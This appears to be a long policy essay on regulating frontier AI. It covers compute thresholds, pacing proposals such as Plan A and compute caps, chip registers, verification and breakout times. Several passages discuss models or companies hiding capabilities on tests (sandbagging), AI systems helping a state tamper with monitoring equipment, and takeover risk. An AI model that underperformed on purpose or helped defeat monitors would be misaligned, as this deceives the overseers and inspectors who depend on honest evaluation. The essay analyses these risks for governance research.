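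California may also come to depend less on the compute threshold. In November a state review recommended baseline standards for all AI companies, with independent testing at every stage of training and development, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). If the state adopted such standards, a developer could no longer avoid every duty by training its model more efficiently.

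### Ability that the count misses

Like efficient pre-training, reinforcement learning can make a model more capable than its FLOP figure suggests. SB 53 counts the compute used for reinforcement learning, and backslashN reports that Anthropic's totals do too, but most published estimates leave it out.

According to 机器之心, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had practically the same error after pre-training, and o3's was only slightly lower. Yet on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, they scored 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5 was clearly better than o3 at predicting text but scored only 137, so a regulator who saw only the pre-training results would have worried more about GPT-4.5 than about o3.

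Counting reinforcement learning solves only part of the problem, because a FLOP of it may add much more ability than a FLOP of pre-training. Two runs of equal size can therefore produce very different models. A regulator could set a separate, lower limit for later training. SB 1047 would have treated a fine-tuned version of a covered model as a new one only if the fine-tuning took more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP. MIRI's draft forbids using more than 10^23 FLOP to train an existing model further, a limit 300 times lower. The stricter rule makes sense if a little reinforcement learning can make an old model dangerous, but it would also restrict firms that adapt models on a large scale for ordinary commercial work.

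Thresholds on training compute don't count the computation a model uses to answer questions. Epoch AI lists settings for this computation, such as "32k thinking", beside many of the scores on its index. One answer takes far less computation than a training run, but a model may give billions of them. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, the total for a widely used model can exceed its training compute by several orders of magnitude. A developer could therefore train a model just below a threshold and make up some of the lost performance by running it for longer on each answer.

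This is less worrying than cheaper training for two reasons. The user has to pay for the extra computation every time, whereas a larger training run improves every later answer. And anyone who wanted to run millions of copies for hours would need a large cluster, which a chip register should list. But a limit on use, like the speed limit in Aguirre's plan, affects far more people than a limit on training. Hospitals, software companies and scientists run models without training any, and they might have to accept slower answers because somebody else could misuse a fast system.

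Developers can also make their models more capable by distilling a stronger one. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives this as one reason for the United States to slow its own companies, because Chinese developers would then have weaker American models to distil and worse methods to steal. A treaty that capped the leading developers would have a similar effect on all those behind them.

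However, a cap can't remove models that already exist. MIRI's draft leaves them in use, so unless inspectors stopped it, a developer could use less than 10^24 FLOP to train a new model on the outputs of one that had taken a hundred times as much. The new model would then be better than the formula predicts. This advantage is probably limited, because a new model gains less from an older model's outputs as it catches up, and under the treaty nobody would be training better models to copy. But the advantage would come early, when governments were still deciding whether the limits worked. A ban on using model outputs as training data would prevent it, but would also take away a technique that small developers use to make cheap models.

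### Lowering the threshold on a schedule

Regulators could answer the main objection by dividing the threshold every year by g, the factor by which algorithmic efficiency improves annually. At g = 6, a limit of 10^26 FLOP would have to fall to about 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP after two years to forbid the same models. With a set schedule, a company planning next year's run knows the limit in advance, and the reductions don't depend on a council or legislature agreeing to act in time.

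The table shows how quickly such a schedule would extend to smaller users. The chip figures are the number of H100s that would reach the limit in 100 days, running at 40% of peak speed.

| Years after the start | Limit at g = 3 | H100s needed | Limit at g = 6 | H100s needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 29,000 | 10^26 | 29,000 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 9,600 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 4,800 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3,200 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 800 |
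| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 1,070 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 130 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 360 | 7.7 × 10^22 | 22 |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10^23 | 120 | 1.3 × 10^22 | 4 |

For the first two years, the limit would affect only companies and the largest research centres. By the fourth year at g = 6, it would reach a university laboratory with three servers of eight chips each, and by the fifth, a laboratory using half of one server. Chips will improve over the same period, so fewer of the newer models would be enough to reach the limit. People with no interest in superintelligence, such as biologists training a model on their own data, would have to apply for a licence or, under a ban, give up the project.

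Inspectors would have a similar problem. They would start by looking for sites with tens of thousands of chips, but after three or four years they would be looking for something that fits in an ordinary office building. The treaty would then need much more intrusive checks on who buys and rents chips, and cloud companies would have to examine thousands of customers they can now safely ignore.

The schedule also depends on an assumed value for g. If negotiators chose 3 and the true figure was 6, the limit after five years would be 32 times too high. The reverse error would make it 32 times too low and forbid much harmless work. An annual review could correct the error, but it would bring back the delay and bargaining that the schedule was meant to avoid. A sensible compromise would be for the limit to fall automatically unless the parties agreed, on evidence, that it should not.

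### Starting far below the frontier

Another reply is to set the threshold well below the level thought to be dangerous, as MIRI does. A ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP would stop developers from training new frontier models, but if the smallest dangerous run now takes 10^26 FLOP, it would take between 2.6 and 4.2 years for better algorithms to bring it under the threshold. Nobody knows whether 10^26 is the right figure. If a dangerous model would take 10^28 FLOP, the ban would remain effective for twice as long.

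The margin also depends on what the limit is meant to prevent. MIRI wants to prevent superintelligence, and hopes that it is some way beyond the best existing models. A government worried mainly about unemployment might want to stop all progress beyond those models, since even a modest improvement could put many people out of work. That government would have a much smaller margin, because developers already know how to train frontier models with less than 10^26 FLOP.

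Under MIRI's draft, users' losses would begin immediately, but they are easier to describe than the losses under a schedule. People could keep using existing models but would miss out on the better ones that companies would otherwise have trained. MIRI accepts that setting the limit too low would sacrifice a huge amount of value. Hobbyists would hardly be affected at first, because runs below 10^22 FLOP need no approval and a single H100 running continuously would take more than nine months to reach that figure.

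Efficiency gains also apply to runs small enough to go unreported. If algorithms become six times more efficient each year (g = 6), a 10^22 FLOP run 2.6 years from now would match a 10^24 FLOP run today, which is where MIRI's ban begins. Governments would have to lower the limit for unreported runs as well, or the treaty would let anyone train, without telling an inspector, models as capable as those it banned when it was signed.

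No fixed margin is large enough for plans meant to last decades. *A Narrow Path* aims to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. A hundredfold margin would last that long only if efficiency grew by no more than about 26% a year, and the published estimates are at least 150%. Efficiency would grow more slowly if companies could no longer test new methods in large runs, and methods can't go on improving sixfold a year forever. But nobody knows where the limit is, which is why MIRI's draft also restricts research on algorithms.

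### Gains that appear only at large scale

The formula with a single g holds only if new methods help small runs as much as large ones, and often they don't. Davidson discusses "scale-dependent" algorithms, which do little for small runs, or even make them worse, but help more as runs grow. Davidson's example is a mixture of experts, a design in which each piece of text passes through only part of the network. In Davidson's invented figures, this design makes a 10^20 FLOP run 1.1 times as efficient and a 10^25 FLOP run four times as efficient.

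This favors a low threshold, because companies measure efficiency gains on their largest models. In the earlier example, the company's new methods seemed to be 3.3 times as efficient as the old ones, but some of that gain came from using them in a larger run. To correct for this, Davidson suggests trying the 2026 methods in a run of the 2025 size, 10^25 FLOP. If the old methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match the result, the gain at constant size is only a factor of 2.5.

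Davidson raises the issue while asking a different question, whether AI systems could rapidly improve themselves without more chips, and concludes that the correction is probably small. Companies seem to measure their progress every few months, and their runs don't grow much in that time. A treaty that cut the largest permitted run a hundredfold would be a much bigger change, so the correction might be bigger too. If g were 6 at the frontier but only 4 for runs of 10^24 FLOP, a hundredfold margin would last 3.3 years instead of 2.6.

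That is a useful extension and places no burden on ordinary users, but there are reasons not to count on it. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B each took between 4 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP, and both beat Llama 3.1-405B on Epoch AI's index, though it used several times as much compute. So runs not far above MIRI's limit can already achieve some large gains. Developers also look for methods that suit the runs they are allowed. Companies that can build huge models have little reason to perfect small ones, but under a ban ambitious researchers would all try to get the most out of 10^24 FLOP.

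Davidson wants AI companies to publish the comparisons needed to measure this effect. An international agency could also commission one training run a year of exactly the permitted size, using the newest methods it knew about, and test the resulting model. By MIRI's estimate, a run of 10^24 FLOP would cost about a million dollars. The agency could then base its next threshold on a real model instead of a disputed value of g. But the companies would have to hand over methods they regard as their most valuable secrets, and the test would not account for a better method that a hidden project had found.

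## The 2026 proposals to limit something other than the size of a run

Even if a threshold falls every year or starts far below the frontier, regulators are still counting the FLOP in single training runs. In 2026, people in and around the AI companies began proposing limits on how much computation a company uses for research, how capable its models may become, and how soon a new model may help build the next one. This approach is usually called "pacing", which Lifland and colleagues define as moderating when AI above a given level of capability gets developed.

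The word "pacing" caught on with an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, in July 2026. More than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed it, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington. They argued that their employers were close to fully automating AI research and that this would pose serious risks. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted the ability to slow down but didn't specify what to limit.

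Any limit has to let a licensing authority tell before training starts whether a run will break it, and let a rival state check the answer. It also has to stay meaningful as algorithms improve. A FLOP threshold meets the first two requirements well but the third poorly.

### Plan A

*AI 2040*, better known as Plan A, is AI Futures Project's year-by-year story of how the United States and China might get through the next 14 years. The group presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the story, a deal between the two governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Thomas Larsen, one of the six authors, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that the development should take "maybe a decade or so" instead of one year.

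Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who wrote a small part of the plan, describes a deal that has to work even if each side expects the other to cheat. The two countries would take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate all existing ones, and move nearly all of them into licensed data centres ("whitesites") that both sides audit. The licence therefore covers the data centre and its owner. Companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek would continue to train models inside, and no run would be illegal merely for exceeding a fixed number of FLOP.

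The plan limits how capable AI may be, with a ceiling that the two governments agree on and raise together. In the story, they stop all large-scale AI research for about six months in 2029, let it speed up in the early 2030s, and hold the ceiling at the level of the most brilliant humans in the mid-2030s. AI systems at that level then spend several years working on how to make superintelligence safe.

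To enforce the ceiling, the governments also limit progress in algorithms. The *AI 2040 transparency plan*, one of the plan's supplements, divides data centres into inference centres and research centres. Inference centres, which handle chatbots and most other commercial uses, run only finished models from an approved list. Training and experiments take place in research centres, where American and Chinese auditors make sure that every company logs its work. AI systems that help with AI research must also run there.

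Nearly all of that research would be public, including the code. Companies would have less reason to race for a better algorithm if their competitors could read it the same day, and outside experts could check whether a model was safe. But secret projects could read the research too. The supplement's very rough guess is that about 67% of algorithmic progress would leak under this arrangement, compared with 14% if researchers were confined to the data centres and forbidden to communicate with anyone outside. The group accepts the leaks because it fears bad regulation more than secret projects.

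### Why every large cluster has to be watched

Under a FLOP threshold, inspectors can ignore a cluster too small to finish a forbidden run in a reasonable time. They can't ignore it so easily under Plan A, because experiments that lead to better algorithms may each need little computation. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, says inspectors must check both that the chips they can see are doing what the owner claims and that there are no others. Without the second check, a company could follow the rules in its declared data centres and break them elsewhere. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) makes the same point about states.

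Lifland thinks ordinary licensing also needs both a record of the chips and verification of their use, because a government that requires approval before training has to know that nobody is training without it.

The AI Futures Project estimates that investigators could locate 98.5% of existing chips. Koopmanschap and Barten are less optimistic, and their figures leave about 5% of the world's 20 million frontier chips, or roughly a million, unaccounted for. Even 1.5% would be about 300,000 chips, though they wouldn't all belong to one government. The AI Futures Project calculates that a country using its hidden share would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, a rapid burst of progress in which AI systems improve AI. The plan tries to finish its work by 2040 partly for this reason and partly because arms control agreements tend to collapse eventually.

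Plan A controls where new chips go but doesn't freeze the number a country may hold. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote Plan A. If the deal breaks down, a country's rival is supposed to be able to destroy the chips that country has added since the deal, either through kill switches or by attacking data centres built in third countries, where an attack would be less likely to start a war. According to the same summary, verification hardware would initially cost single-digit billions of dollars and add perhaps 0.1–1% to the price of each new data centre.

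The plan is much vaguer about who decides what the companies may do. It has no global regulator, so each country regulates its own companies while the others watch. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* welcomes the openness but objects that the plan has no procedure for deciding what to prohibit. Washington and Beijing would have to agree on when to raise the ceiling, which new algorithms to allow, and whether a line of safety research was worth the risk of adding capability. They could deadlock over all three even if they knew a great deal about each other's data centres.

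### Dividing up a company's computation

A simpler idea is to limit how much of its computation a company spends on making AI more capable. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that the company first disclose how it uses its computation. The company would log every job on its chips, recording the type of chip, the hours used, the person or program responsible, and the model or code involved. It would convert the hours into a common unit such as H100-equivalents. Human reviewers and AI would then sort the jobs into categories. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them.

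In their illustration, 64% of a company's computation goes into research that raises capability, 19% into serving customers, and 4% into other research. The rest mainly goes into detecting misuse or sits idle. After a cap, the share for capability research falls to 19% and the share for customers rises to 51%. The company can still earn money from its chips, so a cap hurts it less than switching them off would.

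Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They think this most likely wouldn't be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use the year to set up something more durable, either Plan A or a shutdown like MIRI's.

The cap depends on what counts as research that raises capability. Larsen and Dean include anything with a positive effect on capability, even if it also improves safety, and admit that many cases are borderline. Training a larger model clearly counts, and so does a company's AI agent writing code for that training. But a project to understand a model's reasoning might also reveal how to improve it, and the researchers who want to do the project are the people best placed to judge whether it would.

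Lifland and colleagues would get around this by requiring companies to use at least 70% of their computation to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, with the results and most of the code made public. A company that counted capability research as safety research would pay for all of it and share the benefit with its competitors. But a company may refuse to use its best methods in an experiment if it has to publish them, so the safety research might not cover the company's most capable models. Lifland and colleagues would start the safety minimum at around 5% and raise it if the arrangement worked.

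Serving customers creates another loophole. An outside firm could pay to run a developer's model, use it to produce training data, and sell the data back to the developer. The developer could also train on its customers' conversations. Lifland and colleagues would forbid both practices, and auditors would need access similar to an employee's to enforce the bans.

Larsen and Dean don't think their basic method is reliable enough for a real slowdown, when companies would have strong reasons to cheat. In supplements on the proposal's website, they argue that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of a company's total computation, a company that reported 15% might be using 21%. That would be annoying but tolerable, since the company would still be doing far less research than before.

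Another defect of a percentage limit, which no auditor can fix, is that the allowance grows in proportion to the company's chips. If a company owned the equivalent of a million H100s, its 15% would be 150,000 of them, which at 40% of peak speed can perform about 1.9 × 10^27 FLOP in a year. The company could put all of that into one run almost twice as large as Aguirre's plan would allow. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* instead recommends a hard cap on a company's total computation for internal research. With an allowance of 10,000 H100s, for example, a company would have about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP a year for all its experiments and training, however many chips it bought for its customers.

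### Waiting periods

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written two essays on pacing, the second published on 30 November 2026. He proposes a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, during which a company couldn't use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. A government agency could extend the period. The wait is meant to prevent a chain of models in which each builds the next without people understanding what is happening. In the summer, Lifland and colleagues suggested a stricter version that would let AI companies use only models at least nine months old in their research.

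Amodei also wants the US government to be able to block the release, internal use or training of a frontier model that poses an unacceptable risk. This power resembles a regulator's power to withdraw a licence, but the company risk assessments described in the essay are not applications for permission to begin training.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, ran these ideas through the AI Futures Project's forecasting model:

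| Measure | Estimated median delay |
|---|---|
| 60–90 day waiting period for every improved model, from January 2027 | About 2 months to the full automation of AI research; 3.5–5 months to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
| 14-day waiting period, which Anthropic has promised to try | About 2 weeks and 4 weeks respectively |
| One six-week delay to a pre-training run, while research continues | 2–3 days to the arrival of dangerous capabilities |

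These are medians from very uncertain forecasts, and Lifland suspects the last figure is slightly too low. But the result is awkward for licensing, because the immediate effect of a slow licensing office is to delay training runs. Researchers keep finding better methods while they wait, so a delayed run produces a better model. Lifland calls the accumulated improvements a "software overhang". They could cause a sudden jump in capability when the authority approves a run, or leak to a rival before then.

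If an authority never allows runs above a certain size, rather than delaying them by six weeks, the overhang can only be used in smaller runs. Those runs would still produce more capable models every year, so a licence would work much better alongside a limit on research.

### Loss and measured ability

A regulator could also set a limit on pre-training loss. Loss measures a model's error when it predicts the next piece of text, so a lower loss means better predictions.

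A limit on loss has two advantages for licensing. A developer can use scaling laws to forecast the loss before a large run, and it can't get around the limit with a more efficient pre-training method, because the better method also lowers the loss. But loss doesn't measure the gains from reinforcement learning, as the earlier comparison of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 showed. A developer could therefore stop pre-training just short of the limit and spend the rest of its budget on reinforcement learning. Countries would also have to use the same test text and the same way of measuring loss for their figures to be comparable.

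The alternative is to measure what models can do. Lifland and colleagues suggest a combined index like Epoch AI's, ideally with some private tests that companies can't prepare for and a focus on risky abilities such as AI research. They would use the index to adjust the limits on computation. If scores rose too fast, the government would make companies use less computation for research.

A company might train its model to do badly on these tests. Lifland and colleagues think auditors could usually catch this by training the model further on AI research tasks, which should bring out a hidden ability, and by having AI systems search the company's records for signs of deliberate underperformance. Such underperformance would be harder to catch in another country's military laboratory. Because only an existing model can be tested, an authority could stop a run when an unfinished version reached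 the ceiling, but couldn't refuse the application in advance.

Lifland and colleagues' preferred long-term rule goes further and limits risk itself. Independent assessors would estimate the chance that a company's work would cause an existential catastrophe, and the company would have to keep it below, say, 1% a month. Unlike a cap on computation, this rule would give companies with good safeguards more freedom. But Lifland and colleagues admit that 1% a month is an enormous risk, and compare it with American aviation rules, which allow a catastrophic failure at most once in a billion flight hours. Neither China nor the United States seems likely to accept the word of the other's assessors that the risk was 0.9% and not 2%.

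### What could replace a FLOP threshold

| Limit | Known before training? | Can a rival state check it? | Does it survive better algorithms? | Use in a licensing system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP in one run | Yes | Yes, at monitored sites | No, it has to fall | The existing approach |
| Total research computation | Yes | Yes, if inspectors can find all large clusters and classify the work | Partly; it slows research but still has to fall | Could replace the threshold |
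| Share of computation spent on research | Yes | Same conditions, plus a reliable total | Partly, but the allowance grows with the company | Supplement |
| Waiting period | Yes | Only by seeing what models do inside the company | It keeps the delay but sets no upper limit | Supplement |
| Pre-training loss | Roughly | Only with a shared test and access to the model | For pre-training, but not reinforcement learning | Supplement |
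| Measured ability | No | By joint testing, unless the model hides its ability | Yes | Supplement, or a reason to stop a run |

A cap on total research computation could replace the threshold because every training run would have to fit inside it. It would also cover the small experiments that a limit on single runs misses, so it should reduce g, the annual gain in algorithmic efficiency. If it cut g from 6 to 3, a hundredfold safety margin would last 4.2 years instead of 2.6. That exact figure is unreliable because companies would try to choose better experiments, possibly with help from AI systems.

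A research cap requires much closer inspection than a FLOP threshold, because inspectors have to recognise large training runs and also decide whether a smaller job was research, and if so what kind. A treaty might therefore keep the FLOP threshold, which is easy to enforce, and add the cap once auditors had practised on domestic companies.

Plan A's ceiling on ability could also replace the threshold, but only inside the plan's much larger system. That system would let both governments watch all the research continuously, so they could stop a run halfway instead of having to predict the model's ability from an application form. Without that access, they could apply the ceiling only by testing finished models. *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, which comes from the plan's own circle, says a version mainly limiting computation instead of algorithms would be easier to enforce.

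### Extending American rules to China

Only Plan A starts as an agreement between countries. Larsen and Dean's proposal is for companies, which could begin voluntarily and publish their figures in the safety frameworks that California already requires. Lifland and colleagues wrote their measures for the US government. Amodei's principles are for federal legislation in the US, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei's view that this legislation should set minimum requirements that US states are free to exceed.

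According to Mowshowitz, Amodei thinks the United States has a large enough lead to take reasonable precautions, and can slow China down by other means. He supports three bills for that purpose, including the Chip Security Act. He considers a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

Lifland replies that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, which Lifland and colleagues put at four to eight months in raw capability. They estimate that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped, because Chinese companies now learn so much from American models and algorithms. A domestic slowdown could therefore gain about a year, while an international one could gain years or even decades. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research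 as soon as possible, partly to convince China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China refused a deal and raced ahead, the United States would resume, going only as fast as it had to.

The limits could stay broadly the same in an international agreement, but Lifland and colleagues expect verification to be much harder. A company is unlikely to tamper with the hardware in its own data centres to deceive an auditor, whereas a government might. The two countries would also have to agree on the auditors. If they needed to stop quickly and without preparation, each might have to switch off most of its AI chips, because neither could prove that its chips were only serving customers.

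Devices that record the traffic between chips might avoid this. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a design on MIRI's website, would have the data centre commit to its records in advance. Inspectors would then use computers cut off from any network to check random samples against the recorded traffic. The design is meant to distinguish training from inference and to show whether a data centre runs only approved models. Plan A needs both abilities, and Astral Codex Ten estimates that the technology for the plan's data centres would take one or two years to prepare. The IFP recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to start preparing verification now, before either side agrees to any limits.

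## Whether a register without a stock cap leaves breakout open

Nearly all the plans restrict what owners do with their chips but let them keep the chips. A state could therefore declare every chip it owns, admit every inspector and train nothing forbidden for years. It could then leave or break the agreement and finish a forbidden training run before other states had agreed on a response. The chip register would still be accurate, because the chips would be where the state had said they were.

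The term "breakout" comes from nuclear arms control. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran capped the country's centrifuges and its stock of enriched uranium, so that making enough material for one bomb would take Iran about a year instead of two or three months. The main AI plans do not cap a state's total stock of chips, though ControlAI's plan would limit each data centre and the council in MIRI's plan could limit chip production.

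### How long a breakout takes

The earlier formula for breakout time works for a whole state as well as for one data centre:

breakout time = T ÷ (N × p × u)

T is the size of the forbidden run in FLOP, and N now counts all the state's chips. Their peak speed p is again 10^15 FLOP/s, and they achieve a share u of 40%. For a run of 10^26 FLOP:

- A million H100s need 250,000 seconds, or about 3 days.
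- 100,000 H100s need 29 days.
- 10,000 H100s need 289 days.

Real runs take longer, especially on very large numbers of chips. A million chips spread over several sites would spend much more time waiting for data from one another. If u fell from 40% to 10%, the three days would become twelve.

Developers also can't do all of training in parallel, because each adjustment to the model starts from the result of the one before. Extra chips let a developer process more data per adjustment, but beyond some point the extra data barely helps. If a run needed 500,000 adjustments and none could take less than two seconds, it would last at least 11 days on any number of chips. Reinforcement learning adds more waiting, because the model has to finish an answer before anyone can grade it.

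Engineers also have to prepare by collecting data, writing the training code and fixing faults that appear only in large runs. However, a state could do much of this while it was still a member in good standing. If a treaty limits only the size of runs, preparing data and doing test runs below the threshold are both legal. MIRI's draft also restricts research, so some of the preparation would be a violation, though inspectors would have to find it.

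Better algorithms shorten breakout time by reducing T, the computation needed for a dangerous model. If efficiency improves sixfold and the number of chips triples each year, breakout time falls by a factor of 18 every year. At that rate, a breakout that would take 289 days if started now would take 16 days if started a year from now. A treaty might slow both trends, but a register alone would not slow either of them.

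Negotiators should set T to the size of the smallest dangerous run, not to the treaty's legal limit. A million H100s would pass MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP in 42 minutes, but the resulting model would probably be no more dangerous than many already in use. Nobody knows how large the smallest dangerous run is, so nobody can calculate how long it would take to train a dangerous model after breakout.

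### Who holds the chips

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, three times as many as a year earlier. About 16 million of these were running if installation takes three months, or 12 million if it takes six. Epoch AI thought the total sold would likely grow two- to threefold in 2026, which would bring it to between 40 and 60 million.

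The table shows the shortest possible breakout times for some of the holdings at the end of 2025, ignoring the delays just described. The figure for China comes from Koopmanschap and Barten and leaves out chips whose owners nobody has traced.

| Holder | H100-equivalents | Time for 10^26 FLOP | Time for 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, chips it owns | About 5 million | 14 hours | 6 days |
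| Meta, chips it owns | 2.3 million | 30 hours | 13 days |
| OpenAI, mostly rented | 1.7 million | 41 hours | 17 days |
| All owners traced to China | 1.1 million | 3 days | 26 days |
| One Amazon campus in Indiana, used by Anthropic | 500,000 | 6 days | 58 days |

Google's chips are spread over many sites, and no developer could easily use all of them for one run. The Indiana campus is a more realistic case because its chips are already in one place. A government that took it over could in principle complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in under a week.

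Most of the world's AI chips are used for something other than frontier research. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the frontier divisions of Google and Meta together used less than half of the computing power running at the end of 2025. The rest went to uses such as recommending videos, choosing advertisements and running models that anyone can download. The frontier companies also use much of their computing power to serve customers. In a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo guessed that research and training take perhaps half. Larsen and Dean's illustration put capability research alone at 64%. If that is typical, capability research at these companies uses less than a third of the world's AI computing power.

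This division of work offers only limited protection, because chips that answer customers' questions can quickly be switched to training. But if a government diverted a million chips this way, the services customers use would slow down or stop, and people abroad would notice even without inspectors. A government trying to avoid notice would use chips that had not yet gone into service. By Epoch AI's figures, there were between 4 and 8 million of these chips worldwide at the end of 2025, so a register has to include chips in warehouses.

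### Whether anyone could respond in time

To stop a breakout, the other parties have to detect it, settle any dispute about what they have seen, decide what to do and make the response work, all before the run ends. If detection takes a day, the dispute a week and the decision two weeks, and sanctions start to have a serious effect after six months, the total is about 200 days. That is fast enough to stop a state with 10,000 H100s from reaching 10^26 FLOP. A state with 100,000 would finish the same run about a week after the decision, and one with a million would finish during the dispute.

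Detection could be the quickest step. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that a company audited once a month would have a month to misbehave between visits, whereas Plan A's public research logs would let rival companies and governments see new work almost immediately. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, published by AI Frontiers, describes a simpler method, in which inspectors work alongside the staff of AI companies and data centres, question them and examine the machines. A company would struggle to start a huge training run without these inspectors noticing.

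In *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Forethought is less confident about detection. A state planning a breakout could tamper with the monitoring equipment first, perhaps with the help of millions of AI systems searching for weaknesses. Forethought therefore proposes that AI systems everywhere have safeguards against doing such work.

A government caught attempting breakout could also blame a faulty sensor or claim that the run was safety research. Under MIRI's draft, the United States or China could veto a finding against itself.

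Trade measures are much too slow for a short breakout. Export controls stop a state from getting more chips, but a breakout uses the ones it already has. The threat to cut off supplies that Belfield describes might persuade a country to comply for years, yet have no effect in the week when it decides to break out.

The main studies of verification don't settle whether a response would come in time. Scher and Thiergart expect that some governments will see an advantage in breaking an agreement, but they focus on how others would find out and leave enforcement aside. Koopmanschap and Barten also end their analysis at detection and name the response as a subject for further work. The plans themselves vary widely:

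| Plan | Response to a violation | Could it stop a run within days? |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 treaty | States report suspects to the UN Security Council and negotiate | Not against a permanent member, which has a veto |
| MAGIC | Members restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment | No, the state keeps its existing chips |
| *A Narrow Path* | National regulators shut down companies; other countries impose sanctions on states | Yes against a company, no against a state |
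| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | The host government enforces the pause | Only if that government wants to |
| Belfield's agreement | Members stop selling chips | No |
| Aguirre's plan | Governors stop renewing the chips' permission to run | Yes, if the state hasn't disabled the controls |
| MIRI's draft | Diplomacy and sanctions, then sabotage or military strikes, which may come first in an emergency | Yes, if another power is willing to attack |
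| Plan A | The rival disables or destroys chips added since the deal | Yes for those chips, if the rival is willing |

Only the last three could stop a state with a million chips, and they all involve switching the chips off or destroying them.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) think the threat of sabotage could deter a breakout without any treaty. Under what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, if one state makes an aggressive bid to dominate AI, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds. This would be faster than waiting for a council's verdict, but a government acting alone on bad intelligence might attack a harmless project. Chip-use verification and a register would both make such mistakes less likely. However, attackers could also use the register to locate chips, which gives a nervous government a reason to leave some off it.

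A state that leaves an agreement lawfully gives its rivals more time. The 2023 treaty requires six months' notice. MIRI's draft requires twelve, during which the departing state must hand over or disable its large clusters, so in effect it caps stocks only for states that are leaving. Finke recommends that the limits last for a fixed period, after which a new organisation would set the conditions for safe development. Finke would also let states withdraw earlier in extraordinary circumstances. The prospect of a review might persuade an impatient government to wait.

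But a government that wants to surprise others won't give notice, and even well-established agreements can end quickly. Astral Codex Ten cites New START, the American-Russian nuclear treaty, which broke down over Ukraine in 2023 and expired in 2026, and the Iran deal, which barely lasted two years.

### How low a stock cap would have to be

Negotiators can rearrange the breakout formula to find the largest stock that guarantees a warning time t, in seconds:

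N = T ÷ (t × p × u)

| Smallest dangerous run | Largest stock for 90 days' warning | Largest stock for a year's warning |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 32,000 H100s | 7,900 H100s |
| 10^27 FLOP | 320,000 H100s | 79,000 H100s |
| 10^28 FLOP | 3.2 million H100s | 790,000 H100s |

These numbers are tiny compared with what countries already own. According to Forethought, Plan A assumes that before a deal the United States holds 80% of the world's AI computing power, China 8% and everyone else 12%. Of the 20 million chips sold by the end of 2025, 80% is 16 million. If the smallest dangerous run were 10^26 FLOP, a cap that gave a year's warning would let the United States keep about one in 2,000 of its chips, and China about one in 140 of the chips traced to it.

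If training runs became dangerous only at 10^28 FLOP, a stock cap could let China keep most of its chips and the United States about one in 20. The right cap, like the right training threshold, therefore depends on how much compute a dangerous run needs, which is unknown. Both limits would have to fall as algorithms improved, because a dangerous run would then need less compute.

ControlAI's cap on each data centre avoids these cuts but offers much less protection. Koopmanschap and Barten list the limits in the 2025 edition of *A Narrow Path* as 10^27 FLOP for a training run and 10^19 FLOP/s for a data centre's computing speed, the equivalent of 10,000 H100s. A data centre at that limit would take eight years to complete a forbidden run, as in the earlier example, but a hundred of them, linked with no loss of speed, would take 29 days.

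In their answer to the breakout objection, Scher and colleagues at MIRI consider a much stricter measure, in which countries would dismantle their AI chips and the factories that make them. They say a state might then need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against dismantling because they want people to keep the benefits of existing models, and they are optimistic that verification and the will to enforce the agreement would stop "rogue states". That is a reasonable answer for a country with a few thousand chips and no powerful allies, but it doesn't address a breakout by one of the two states that run the agreement.

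### Freezing the number of chips

A more modest cap would let countries keep their chips but not add to them. This wouldn't lengthen any country's breakout time, but it would remove one of the two reasons breakout times are falling rapidly.

Forethought argues for starting with a freeze because the collapse of Plan A could lead to a very fast intelligence explosion. Plan A holds back algorithms while the world's computing power grows about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033, and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times the computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year without the deal could therefore take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. A state that broke the deal would also have a collection of published but forbidden algorithms ready to use.

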